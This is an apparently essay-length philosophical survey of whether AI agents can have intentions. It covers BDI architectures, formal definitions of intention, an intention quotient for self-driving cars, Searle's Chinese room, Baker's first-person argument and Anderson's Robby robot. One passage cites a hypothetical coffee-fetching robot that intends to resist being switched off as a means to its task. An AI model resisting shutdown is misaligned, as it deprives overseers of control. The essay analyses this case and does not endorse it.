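| Filter | Mopping takes half an hour, which clashes with being on the charger by 3:00 | Mopping leaves the list of options but remains a desire |
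| Adopt an intention | The program commits to the remaining option | New intention: bring Ann a cup |
| Choose a plan | The program finds a suitable plan in its library | Stored under the intention: go to the cupboard, open it, take a cup, carry it to Ann |
| Act | The robot drives to the cupboard and pulls the door, which doesn't open | The plan is marked as stuck at "open it" |
| Reconsider | The program checks whether it can still get a cup | New belief: the cupboard is locked. The intention stays |
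| Choose a plan again | The program finds a plan for locked doors | Placed on top of the stuck plan: get the key from the drawer, unlock the door |
| Act again | The robot unlocks the cupboard and brings the cup | New belief: Ann has a cup. The program deletes the desire and the intention |

The robot's attempt failed at the locked door, but the intention, the item "bring Ann a cup", remained in memory and made the program search for another means. In Rao and Georgeff's system, an intention is a stack of plans. The program puts a plan for a smaller task on top, removes it when that task is done, and continues with the plan underneath.

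According to Agiollo and Omicini, most BDI systems use plans fixed in advance rather than plans the agent works out for itself. This robot fetches the key only because somebody foresaw locked cupboards. If the library had no plan for locked cupboards and no plan for getting cups elsewhere, the program would delete the intention as impossible.

How long the robot persists depends on its rule for dropping intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe three such rules. A blindly committed robot rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment, so it would reject the belief that the house had run out of cups. A single-minded robot would accept that belief and give up, but it wouldn't give up merely because its desires had changed. An open-minded robot would also give up if it no longer desired that Ann have a cup. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice of rule to the user.

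### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention in terms of goals and beliefs. To have a goal, in their sense, is to have chosen it, which means that it comes about in every future the agent has selected to aim for. A goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it knowingly. In simplified notation, with BEL for "the agent believes that":

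PGOAL(p) = GOAL(p will be true) and BEL(p isn't true yet) and the agent keeps the goal until BEL(p is true) or BEL(p will never be true)

INTEND(a) = PGOAL(the agent has done a, and believed just beforehand that it was about to do a)

The belief in the second line rules out accidental success. If the robot intends to open the cupboard but opens it by accidentally bumping into it, the robot hasn't done what it intended.

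An agent that drops its goals only on these two grounds would carry on even if Ann said she no longer wanted a cup. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) calls such an agent "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a relativised commitment, which adds a third ground. The agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that a further condition q, the background reason for the goal, is false. In the robot's case, q is that Ann wants a cup.

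The definition captures what separates an intention from a passing desire, but it makes an agent's present intentions depend on its future. Suppose a power cut at 2:50 wipes the robot's memory while it is looking for the key. The robot then loses its goal without believing that Ann has a cup, that she can never have one or that she no longer wants one. The definition implies that it never had a persistent goal and so never intended to bring the cup. It would be more natural to say that the robot had the intention and lost it, as people can forget what they meant to do. A defender of the definition could require only that the robot be disposed to keep the goal while its memory is working, but would then need to say what that disposition consists of.

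Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that some logics treat intention as a basic notion, alongside belief and goal, while others define it in terms of these. Rao and Georgeff treat it as basic. On their approach, an agent that gives up easily still has intentions, although it holds them weakly, whereas under Cohen and Levesque's definition it may have none.

### Foreseen side effects

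A robot can intend to open a cupboard door and believe that the door will squeak without intending the squeak. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in their lecture slides on practical reasoning, give the example of someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but does not therefore intend the pain.

A formal definition can easily get this wrong. The robot is certain that the door will squeak, so every future it has selected contains a squeak, and on Cohen and Levesque's definition of a goal it has chosen the squeak too. But it isn't committed to the squeak. If somebody oils the hinge, the robot will stop believing that the door will squeak and will drop the squeak from its goals, even though it has neither made the squeak nor come to believe that squeaking is impossible. It will look for another way to get the cup if the door is locked, but it won't look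 for another way to squeak.

This solution works only if the robot's beliefs can change. If the robot could never stop believing that Ann gets a cup if and only if the door squeaks, it would keep or drop the two goals together, and the definition would count both as intended.

Rao and Georgeff's logic has a similar but broader flaw. Under its rules, an agent believes, desires and intends everything that is logically true, so the robot intends that the cup either is or isn't in the cupboard. This does no harm in practice, because their working programs don't reason with the full logic, which would be far too slow. A logic of intention can therefore be useful to engineers without describing intention accurately.

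### Agents without a list of intentions

The robot could also have learnt to fetch cups by reinforcement learning. It would then have a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and quite possibly nothing labelled "intention". In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out that investigators can read a BDI agent's intentions in its code, but not a learned agent's. The researchers wanted a way to tell, after a self-driving car has hit someone, whether the car acted as if it were trying to hit them.

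They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. From this model they compute three probabilities of reaching the event in question, such as a collision. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give, and P_π is the probability under the agent's own policy π. The intention quotient is

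ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The quotient is 1 if the agent does all it can to bring about the event and 0 if it does all it can to prevent the event. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much difference the agent could make.

For example, suppose the most dangerous driving would give a 0.9 chance of a collision, the safest would give 0.1, and the car's own driving gives 0.7. The quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the scope is 0.8. A moment later the car is sliding on ice, and the three figures are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94. The quotient is now 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, but the scope is only 0.05, so this high quotient means very little. Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate a quotient for the whole journey by averaging the quotients, weighted by scope. For these two moments, the weighted average is about 0.75.

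In their simulated case, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope was at least 0.5. The car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope was 0.18, so there was too little evidence to decide.

They then generated counterfactual runs of the accident, varying where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Over 21 runs, including the original, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, and they concluded there was evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. Two other driving policies had seemed almost indistinguishable from this one in the original accident. One ended with a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against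 intention. The other stayed at about 0.53 even after 100 runs, so the result was inconclusive.

The counterfactual runs help because they include situations in which the car could have done more to avoid the pedestrian. But the quotient doesn't distinguish an intended outcome from a side effect. A robot that goes straight to the cupboard has almost the highest possible chance of making the door squeak, and since it could have stayed away, the scope is large too. It might score 0.95 for the squeak, even though the squeak plays no part in its reasons. If the cups were moved to the table, the robot would leave the cupboard alone, which would show that it wasn't aiming for the squeak. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' automatic methods wouldn't generate this run, because they keep only runs that end in the event.

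The method also doesn't account for beliefs, so a car that failed to detect the pedestrian could score as high as one that aimed at her. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept this limit and claim only incomplete evidence of intentional behaviour.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Side effects are easier to exclude if we ask *why* the agent acts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that thing. They assume that the agent has a probability for each way the world might work and a utility, a number for how good each outcome is, and that it maximises expected utility. In simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if, for some alternative action *a′*,

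EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have made it),

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. EU stands for expected utility.

Suppose that Ann's having a cup is worth 10 to the robot, the trip is worth −2 and the squeak −1. Fetching the cup is then worth 7, and staying put is worth 0. If Ann were going to get a cup anyway, staying put would be worth 10 and the robot would stay, so it intends her to have the cup. If the door were going to squeak anyway, staying put would be worth −1 and the robot would still go, so it doesn't intend the squeak. The cup and the squeak together would also pass the test, because staying put would then be worth 9, but the rule about smaller sets removes the squeak because the cup alone is enough.

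The definition refers to sets of outcomes because an agent sometimes has several reasons for a choice and no single one accounts for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who gets one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and running either reduces his utility by one unit. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. He would still run the programme if only the five schools (worth 5) or only the four clinics (worth 4) were guaranteed without it, but he would do nothing if both (worth 9) were guaranteed. If we also compare it with the other programme, the schools alone pass the test, because with five schools guaranteed the other programme would be worth 5 + 5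 − 1 = 9. The clinics then no longer count as intended, as if they were a side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let whoever applies the definition choose which alternatives to compare. They suggest inaction as a natural default, sometimes along with what society regards as the moral choice. This gives sensible answers in their examples, but two people could apply the definition to the same man and disagree about what he intended.

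Their treatment of Davidson's climber raises a similar problem. They rightly conclude that he didn't intend to let go, because he had no alternative when his nerves loosened his grip. But we say he had no alternative because his nerves loosened his grip and he didn't choose to let go, which is what a theory of intention was supposed to explain.

### From variables to particular outcomes

Suppose a surgeon operates because it is the only chance of saving the patient, and the patient dies. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending a particular outcome. Among other conditions, it must be the best outcome the action could have had.

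Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, argue that this condition fails. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets its reward from the time people spend watching. It can keep users watching by showing them addictive videos. A user who fell asleep with the app running would earn it even more reward, but no choice of video can make that happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the sleeping user's "watching" but not the watching that it causes.

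Ward and colleagues instead apply the test directly to particular outcomes. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The surgeon didn't intend the patient's death, because withholding surgery would also have led to death but wasn't just as good. Had the patient survived, the surgeon would have intended that, because there would have been no reason to operate if the patient would have survived without surgery. They also apply the guarantee only in circumstances where the agent's action affects the outcome. The recommender therefore intends an awake user to watch, but intends nothing about a user who would have left the app on regardless of what it showed.

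The definition counts means as intended along with ends. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetching coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends each of them, including staying switched on. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes according to its own model of the world. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and gets so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he didn't intend this death.

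Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out commitment. It covers the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. A robot that forgot everything and recalculated from scratch each second could satisfy their definition throughout its trip to the cupboard without ever committing to bringing the cup. Cohen and Levesque's definition would exclude this robot, but it starts from the agent's goals and beliefs, so it is little help with a learned agent whose goals and beliefs are unknown.

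### Fixing the outcome and watching

Ward and colleagues' definition also refers to the agent's beliefs and utilities, so they offer a second version for when only behaviour can be observed. The experimenter fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was intended, subject to the same rule about smaller sets.

They apply this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by this definition it did intend to get the coin. In ordinary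 levels both agents run to the right and collect the coin, so watching them there wouldn't show the difference.

This test is much like playing the song for a baby whether or not she pulls the string. It identifies what the behaviour is for, but a thermostat passes it too. If the sun is going to keep the room warm, the heating stays off, so the thermostat would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. They also prove that their two versions of the definition agree if the system does the best thing in every altered environment and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. Neither thermostats nor babies meet those conditions.

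### Learned agents and labelled intentions

Many researchers now combine machine learning with the BDI design because a learned model can adapt to situations for which nobody wrote a plan. Agiollo and Omicini report dozens of new frameworks a year, in which a learned model may take over any part of the cycle, such as interpreting sensor data, proposing options or choosing actions.

Agiollo and Omicini also worry about the opposite trend, in which many builders of agents based on language models (neural networks trained to continue text) leave out beliefs, desires and intentions altogether because the model performs well without them. Following Ricci and colleagues, Agiollo and Omicini call this "eliminativism" and argue that it makes complex systems harder to engineer properly. Their survey includes agents whose builders never mention BDI, provided that the agents' parts correspond to beliefs,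 desires and intentions. For instance, if an agent keeps a written description of its surroundings and consults it before acting, they treat the description as its beliefs.

That seems reasonable, because what matters is what an item does in the program. If a programmer renamed the robot's list of intentions "list 7" throughout the code, the robot would still go and find the key. Conversely, a program could write "intention: bring Ann a cup" in a log after each action and never read the log, so the line would have no effect on what the program does.

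An engineer can tell an intention from a log entry by changing the item, as with a tower-building machine's description of its tower. If the item is an intention, replacing "cup" with "plate" should make the robot keep looking for a plate when a door is locked, and turn down tasks that would prevent it from bringing one. Changing a log entry would have neither effect. The same check works for a language-model agent that keeps a written plan, and is worth making because the agent may produce a sensible plan and then act in ways that don't depend on it.

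## Whether a program could have an intention or only simulate one

If someone changes "cup" to "plate" in a household robot's list of intentions, the robot will look for a plate, so the item affects its behaviour in at least some of the ways that an intention affects a person's. The philosopher John Searle would say that the robot still intends nothing, because neither word means anything to it. His argument is about intentionality in general, but it also applies to intentions, since a state that isn't about cups can't be an intention to bring one.

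### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) criticises claims made about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in AI claimed that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle calls strong AI. He does not object to weak AI, which treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind.

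Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese. People pass in batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

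The Chinese room thought experiment can also be applied to intention. Suppose somebody asks the man in the room, in Chinese, what he is doing on Friday, and the rules lead him to pass back the Chinese for "I'm going to visit my sister". He doesn't know that he has announced a visit, and he may not have a sister. He does intend to follow the rules, but the answer doesn't express that intention.

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle sets out the argument behind his Chinese room story. A program consists entirely of formal rules (syntax), but minds have states with meaning (semantics), and syntax isn't enough for semantics. He concludes that no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind.

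Searle thinks that machines can think, since he counts people as machines, and that an artificial machine could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He leaves open what else might have those powers, and compares this to the question of whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. So he could accept that a robot might one day intend to bring a cup, but not that its program alone would give it that intention.

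Searle's argument is weakest where it extends a claim about programs to the machines that run them. A program on paper is purely formal, but a robot running it is a physical object, with states that cause other states and turn its wheels. Searle replies that a program's only causal power is to produce its own next stage, and that any other powers belong to the hardware. That may be true of the program, but the claim that a robot intends to bring a cup is about the whole robot, including its hardware.

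### The systems and robot replies

Researchers at Berkeley told Searle that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

Searle argues that if a man memorised the whole program and still understood no Chinese, then nothing in him would understand it either. This doesn't follow, because a part of a man can have a property that he lacks, such as a heart that weighs about 300 grams. Searle's better argument is that the only reason to think something in the man understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what the two sides dispute. He adds that a stomach also turns inputs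 into outputs, and nobody thinks it understands anything. But his own evidence is no better, since the man can report only on what he himself understands.

The memorised system clearly falls short as a case of intention, because whatever produces its replies doesn't guide what the man does. If someone tells it in Chinese that the building is on fire, it replies in Chinese that it is leaving at once, but the man stays in his chair.

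One reply that Searle heard at Yale would repair this fault by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that the robot really would leave. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others drive the motors, but the man doesn't know this. He doesn't intend to move the robot's arm, and Searle says the robot has no such intention either. *Can Computers Think?* adds that even if a hamburger in the robot's hand triggers the symbol for a hamburger, this connection gives the symbol no meaning unless some mind represents the connection.

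People would have trouble meeting that condition too. When Ann sees a cup, no nerve cell in her brain knows that light from a cup made it fire. If her states are about cups anyway, their connection to cups can apparently make them so without any part of her knowing about it. Searle would say that brains have the right causal powers, but then his argument depends on those powers, and the ignorance of the man in the room no longer matters.

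Understanding a language may also be the wrong test for intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might accept that a sophisticated robot has desires and beliefs like a dog's, even if it understood no natural language. Babies don't understand a language either, and people don't think this settles whether they intend to reach for a rattle.

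Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to attribute intentionality to it, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thinks we should withdraw the attribution once we found that a formal program produced the behaviour. This assumes that if a program explains the behaviour, an intention doesn't. But when Ann goes to the cupboard for a cup, finding the nerve cells that move her doesn't make us doubt that she intends to get one. Likewise, in a robot with a belief-desire-intention design, the program may be how the intention produces the behaviour.

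### Storms and sums

Searle asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, when nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. He could ask the same about intention. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, cites a paper by Anil Seth on conscious AI as a recent example of the comparison. Reichert accepts the comparison as a reminder that a simulation isn't automatically the thing it simulates, but not as an argument by itself.

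*Dancing pixies* (2009), a Conscious Entities blog post, points out that choosing rain as the example of a simulation assumes that the material matters, because rain has to consist of water. A later Conscious Entities post (2014) suggests that simulation fails to produce physical things but does seem to work for abstract ones. A computer that simulates someone adding 2 and 2 gets 4, and it is hard to say what this sum lacks that a real one has.

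Searle replies that the computer prints "4" without any idea that it means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* states the weak AI view more strongly, saying that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. But Searle grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", though he denies that it has intentionality. If a machine can calculate without understanding numbers, then a computer that simulates addition is actually adding.

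Searle later argued more radically, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that nothing computes except relative to an observer who treats its physical states as symbols. On the standard definition, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states, but somebody would still have to count a voltage as a 1.

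He is right that a voltage isn't a 1 in itself, but the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If Ann's neighbour reads the robot's memory as a list of cricket scores, the robot will still fetch the key and unlock the cupboard.

Intending seems more like doing a sum than like a storm. A simulated storm brings no real rain, but the robot's stored item has the effects of an intention. It makes the robot look for a key and turn down other tasks, and Ann ends up with a real cup. If intending is only being settled on something and guided by it, what the robot is made of shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether an adding machine is brass or plastic.

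Searle thinks that intentionality, like lactation, is a biological process that no simulation could carry out. We can test whether a liquid is milk without knowing where it came from, but he offers no comparable test for intentionality, only the requirement that the system have the brain's relevant causal powers.

The comparison with a sum is also limited, because a sum is correct whether its numerals stand for cups or planets, while an intention to bring a cup succeeds only if someone brings a cup. Something therefore has to connect the intention with cups in particular.

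### Baker's argument from the first person

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gives computers the benefit of the doubt about meaning. She allows, for the sake of argument, that their internal states can have content, and argues that they still can't intend anything:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. Formulating intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
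3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

Therefore machines are not agents.

The first premise is a definition that doesn't require an agent to put its intentions into words, since someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without telling himself so.

For the second premise, Baker relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who holds that to intend something is to be disposed to think and endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". He calls this a practition, to distinguish it from a proposition. Someone who predicts "I shall be late" is thinking a proposition about his future, but when he decides "I shall go home", the thought links him to the action in a practical way that tends to bring it about.

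Baker uses a story to show why the "I" matters. Kidnappers abduct J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont, and he forgets who he is. He scrapes a living on a sheep farm, where he reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, around when the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Believing something about oneself is different from believing it about somebody who happens to be oneself.

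Baker argues that intending also requires this kind of self-reference. A man who intends to go home must, on her account, connect going home with himself, thought of as himself. If the sheep farmer read that J. Johnson's family wanted him back in New York, he might heartily endorse the thought "J. Johnson shall go home" and carry on feeding the sheep, because he does not know that he is Johnson.

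Her third premise needs more defence, since a computer can easily print "I". She points out that a bottle of poison can be labelled "Don't drink me". In her view, nobody could program a first-person perspective, because no rule leads from facts about a person to the discovery that one is that person. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he had killed Laius.

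Baker also argues that a computer can be wrong about whose state it is reporting when it says "I", but a person can't. If Smith complains of heartburn, she may really be having a mild heart attack, but nobody can correct her by saying that the heartburn is Ralph's. A computer might answer a question about itself correctly when the question uses its name, but answer as if it were another computer whenever it has to say "I". Baker says that for a machine, scanning itself is no different from scanning a unit that happens to be itself, and she compares it to a self-defrosting refrigerator.

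The confused computer proves less than Baker needs. A toddler who says "you" when he means "I" makes a similar mistake with words, but he still knows whose stomach hurts. Some machines, unlike the refrigerator, also treat information about themselves differently from information about a unit that happens to be them, much as Johnson does. Suppose the household robot can read a maintenance list, on which unit 12 is due for charging, but has no record that it is unit 12. It does nothing about the entry, but when its own battery runs low, a signal sends it to the charger. Baker could reply that the signal is only wiring and the robot never thinks of itself. She would then need to show that intending requires more than this difference, which the Johnson story doesn't show.

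### Intending without a concept of oneself

Berkich (2018) notes in *Machine Intentions* that Baker's third premise, that machines lack a first-person perspective, is too weak. To show that computers *can't* act, she needs machines to lack that perspective necessarily, not just at present. Berkich then attacks the second premise, which depends on Castañeda. Davidson's account, in which a desire and a belief cause the action in the right way, doesn't include the thought "I shall do A".

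Baker could object that the belief must still be about oneself, so the cook who adds sage has to believe that *he* will improve the stew by adding it. Berkich answers that an agent can have a belief that is in fact about itself without thinking of itself as itself. The cook may believe only that adding sage improves the stew, and so add it. This seems right for much of what people do.

Berkich also imagines a caveman who must endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before he can run from a sabre-toothed tiger, and so loses time. This example is less convincing because intending is a disposition on Castañeda's account and Baker doesn't require words, so the caveman could meet the requirement while running.

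Infants are a bigger problem for the 1981 argument. A baby who reaches for a rattle is hardly endorsing thoughts about herself, yet in a footnote Baker wants to attribute intentions to some young children who may not even have the concept of a cause. According to Berkich, her later work accommodates infants by distinguishing a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and adult animals of other species also have. The rudimentary perspective is enough for a minimal, unreflective form of agency. For example, a dog that wants its bone can reason from where it is, go to the place where it buried the bone and dig, all without any concept of itself.

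This revision allows that babies have intentions, but it removes the easiest argument against machines having them. If a rudimentary perspective is enough for some intentions, a sceptic has to show that machines can't have even that. Berkich complains that Baker never explains how children get from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one. Children evidently make this transition as they grow up, so it would help to know whether it depends on something that a machine must lack.

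Berkich also thinks that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that follows a route set by the notches someone cut in a plastic disk. But machines can have sensors, learn by trial and error, evolve by mutation and selection, or write further programs, as if the car could cut new notches whenever it met an obstacle. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers made maps and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention of the crudest sort, and admits that someone still has to show that computers can have beliefs and desires.

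Learning doesn't by itself answer Baker's argument. If no amount of third-person information leads to the thought "that's me", it makes no difference whether a programmer supplied the information or the machine collected it. But a sensor can supply information from the machine's own position. A rover's camera can show that a rock is three metres ahead of the rover. That is at least the spatial part of a point of view, and the dog digging for its bone may not need much more.

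### Robots that raise their arms

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, takes Wittgenstein's question of how raising an arm differs from the arm's merely going up and asks it about a robot. A technician can lift a robot's arm to check its alignment, as a doctor might lift a patient's. A short circuit can make the arm go up, as a seizure can in a person. The robot does not raise its arm in either case. On Searle's view, a person raises an arm only when an intention causes the movement. We make the same distinction with the robot, so Hauser concludes that either robots have intentions or something other than intention makes the difference.

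An act involves more than the event it brings about, but the extra part need not be an intention. When the wind uproots a tree, the extra part is only a cause. Hauser therefore looks for a stronger kind of action, one that is intentional under one description but not under another. A man who turns on a light may unintentionally alert a prowler, and so may a robot programmed to turn on lights.

Hauser's other example is a computer running DOS, an operating system of the time. When given the print command, the computer gets the printer ready. Because his printer is east of the computer, the computer also sends electrical signals east. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still get it ready, but would send the signals west. Hauser concludes that the computer acts under the description "get the printer ready" and not under "send signals east".

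Searle warned that anyone who takes talk of computers' mental states literally will soon have to say that water ingeniously seeks the easiest way downhill. Hauser replies that people can tell when they are speaking figuratively. They hear "DOS recognised the print command" as a plain report and "DOS erased my files because it hates me" as a joke. This is weak evidence, because people may say that a robot wants something without believing the want is real. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) recommends studying when and why people who attribute mental states to robots believe those states are real.

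Moving the printer provides a better argument, since the result doesn't depend on how anyone talks. It shows what the process is directed at, which is evidence of a goal. But a thermostat would pass a similar test, so passing this one can't show that the computer has settled on anything.

Gunderson (1994), in *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots*, accepts that such machines act, and even that they act under one description and not another. He also accepts that they really detect and calculate, but denies that any of this is evidence of a mind. Since we are convinced that the machines aren't conscious, he argues, we should conclude that detecting and calculating don't require a mind. Hauser (1994), in *Propositional Actitudes*, replies that what the machines do is a reason to attribute mental properties to them unless something overrides it. He thinks their apparent lack of consciousness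 can't override it, because the evidence about consciousness is too disputed and consciousness is too loosely connected to the rest of the theory.

In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) had made a related complaint against the psychologist Stevan Harnad. Harnad proposed a tougher test for machines, covering what they do with their bodies as well as with words. But he also denied that any behavioural test could provide even probable grounds for attributing thought, Hauser points out, because he held that private experience is the only evidence of consciousness.

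Gunderson's position is reasonable for calculation, since few people who use a pocket calculator conclude that it has a mind. The position is harder to maintain for intention. Suppose we describe intending, without mentioning consciousness, as being in a state that settles a system on an outcome and guides it there. A machine in such a state intends something, and the only remaining question is whether to call the state mental. To reject this conclusion, Gunderson would have to say that the description leaves something out.

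### Whose purpose it is

A more familiar objection is that a machine's purposes belong to its designer or user. Searle says that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. Philosophers call such intentionality derived. The words on a shopping list, for example, get their meaning from people. Berkich describes a parallel distinction between original and derived agency. If a robot's agency is derived, its actions are an extension of the engineer's.

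Alan Turing considered a version of this objection in 1950, in a passage that Berkich quotes. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a simple program could imitate it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good. Some readers found it paradoxical that a machine could change its own rules. Turing answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and hinted at a comparison with the Constitution of the United States.

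A child machine would get many of its aims from its teachers, as a human child does. Parents may plan for their daughter to become a doctor, and she may come to intend it because of them, but the intention is still hers. Evolution also shapes what she wants. It gave her a taste for sugar, yet nobody attributes the intention to evolution when she takes a biscuit. Upbringing is the closer parallel to programming, because parents and programmers have intentions and evolution doesn't.

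One reason to call the intention hers is that it no longer depends on theirs. She might stick to it even if they changed their minds, and she can weigh it against other things she wants and give it up. A shopping list can do neither. The household robot would keep looking for the key if Ann changed her mind about the cup without telling it, but a runaway lawnmower would also keep cutting grass, so persistence alone doesn't make an intention the robot's own. And when the robot weighs fetching the cup against mopping the floor, it uses priorities that somebody else gave it.

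A machine can learn without choosing its own goal. One of Berkich's improved toy cars learns a route by recutting its disk according to whether it is getting closer to its goal, but somebody else chose that goal. Training can also sometimes produce a goal that nobody chose. For example, one game-playing agent kept running past a coin right in front of it to reach the end of the level, which its trainers hadn't asked it to do. Even so, the agent may not have intended anything.

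### Robby and Sally

The problem with machine intentions may be what they are about, whoever supplied them. In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) considers the popular theories on which a state is about something if it plays the right role in the system and has the right causal connections with the world. He calls this functional intentionality, and describes a robot, Robby, that meets these conditions but isn't conscious.

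In 2050, John has built a robot, Robby, to mine a rare medicine on a distant planet. When Robby's sensors detect the medicine, it outputs a spoken report of the amount and depth, with a question about whether to dig. After several years the medicine's price collapses, and John moves Robby to another planet that has a valuable solvent. By luck, the sensors respond to the solvent as they did to the medicine. Robby digs up the solvent, while its central program still produces sentences about wanting to provide the world with medicine.

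John fits a simple translation module between the program and the voice, so that people hear Robby talk about solvent when the program's output is about medicine. He fits another between the microphones and the program, which turns people's talk of solvent back into talk of medicine.

It is now unclear what Robby wants. If the modules are part of Robby, everything it says and does fits a desire for solvent. If they are attachments, Robby still wants medicine and John is tricking it. Anderson argues that functional theories provide no principled way to choose between these interpretations, and calls this the composition problem. He concludes that Robby's words mean only what it suits John to make them mean.

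Anderson contrasts Robby with Sally, a neighbour who is kidnapped and taken to an alien planet. Her senses malfunction so that she believes she is at home growing flowers when she is really mining the solvent, and translation devices in her brain hide the mistake. It would be outrageous to say that she now wants to mine. If she discovered the truth after fifty years, she could rightly protest that she had thought she was raising plants. Anderson explains the difference by arguing that Sally is an object of moral concern because she is conscious, and so it matters to her how we interpret what she says. On his view, only such beings can have genuine beliefs, so dogs can have them but thermostats and Robby can't.

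Sally seems to want something more definite than Robby does, but not necessarily because she is conscious. Her idea of a flower is connected with petals, scents and the garden she remembers, while Robby, as described, has little more than a detector and a name. Anderson invites readers who find Robby too simple to add further capacities. Suppose Robby remembers the first planet, stores facts about which illnesses the medicine treats, and would stop digging if it learned that no patient had received any. There would then be much better reason to say that it had wanted the medicine all along, whether or not it was conscious.

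Even if nothing determines whether Robby means medicine or solvent, it may still intend to dig at a particular spot.

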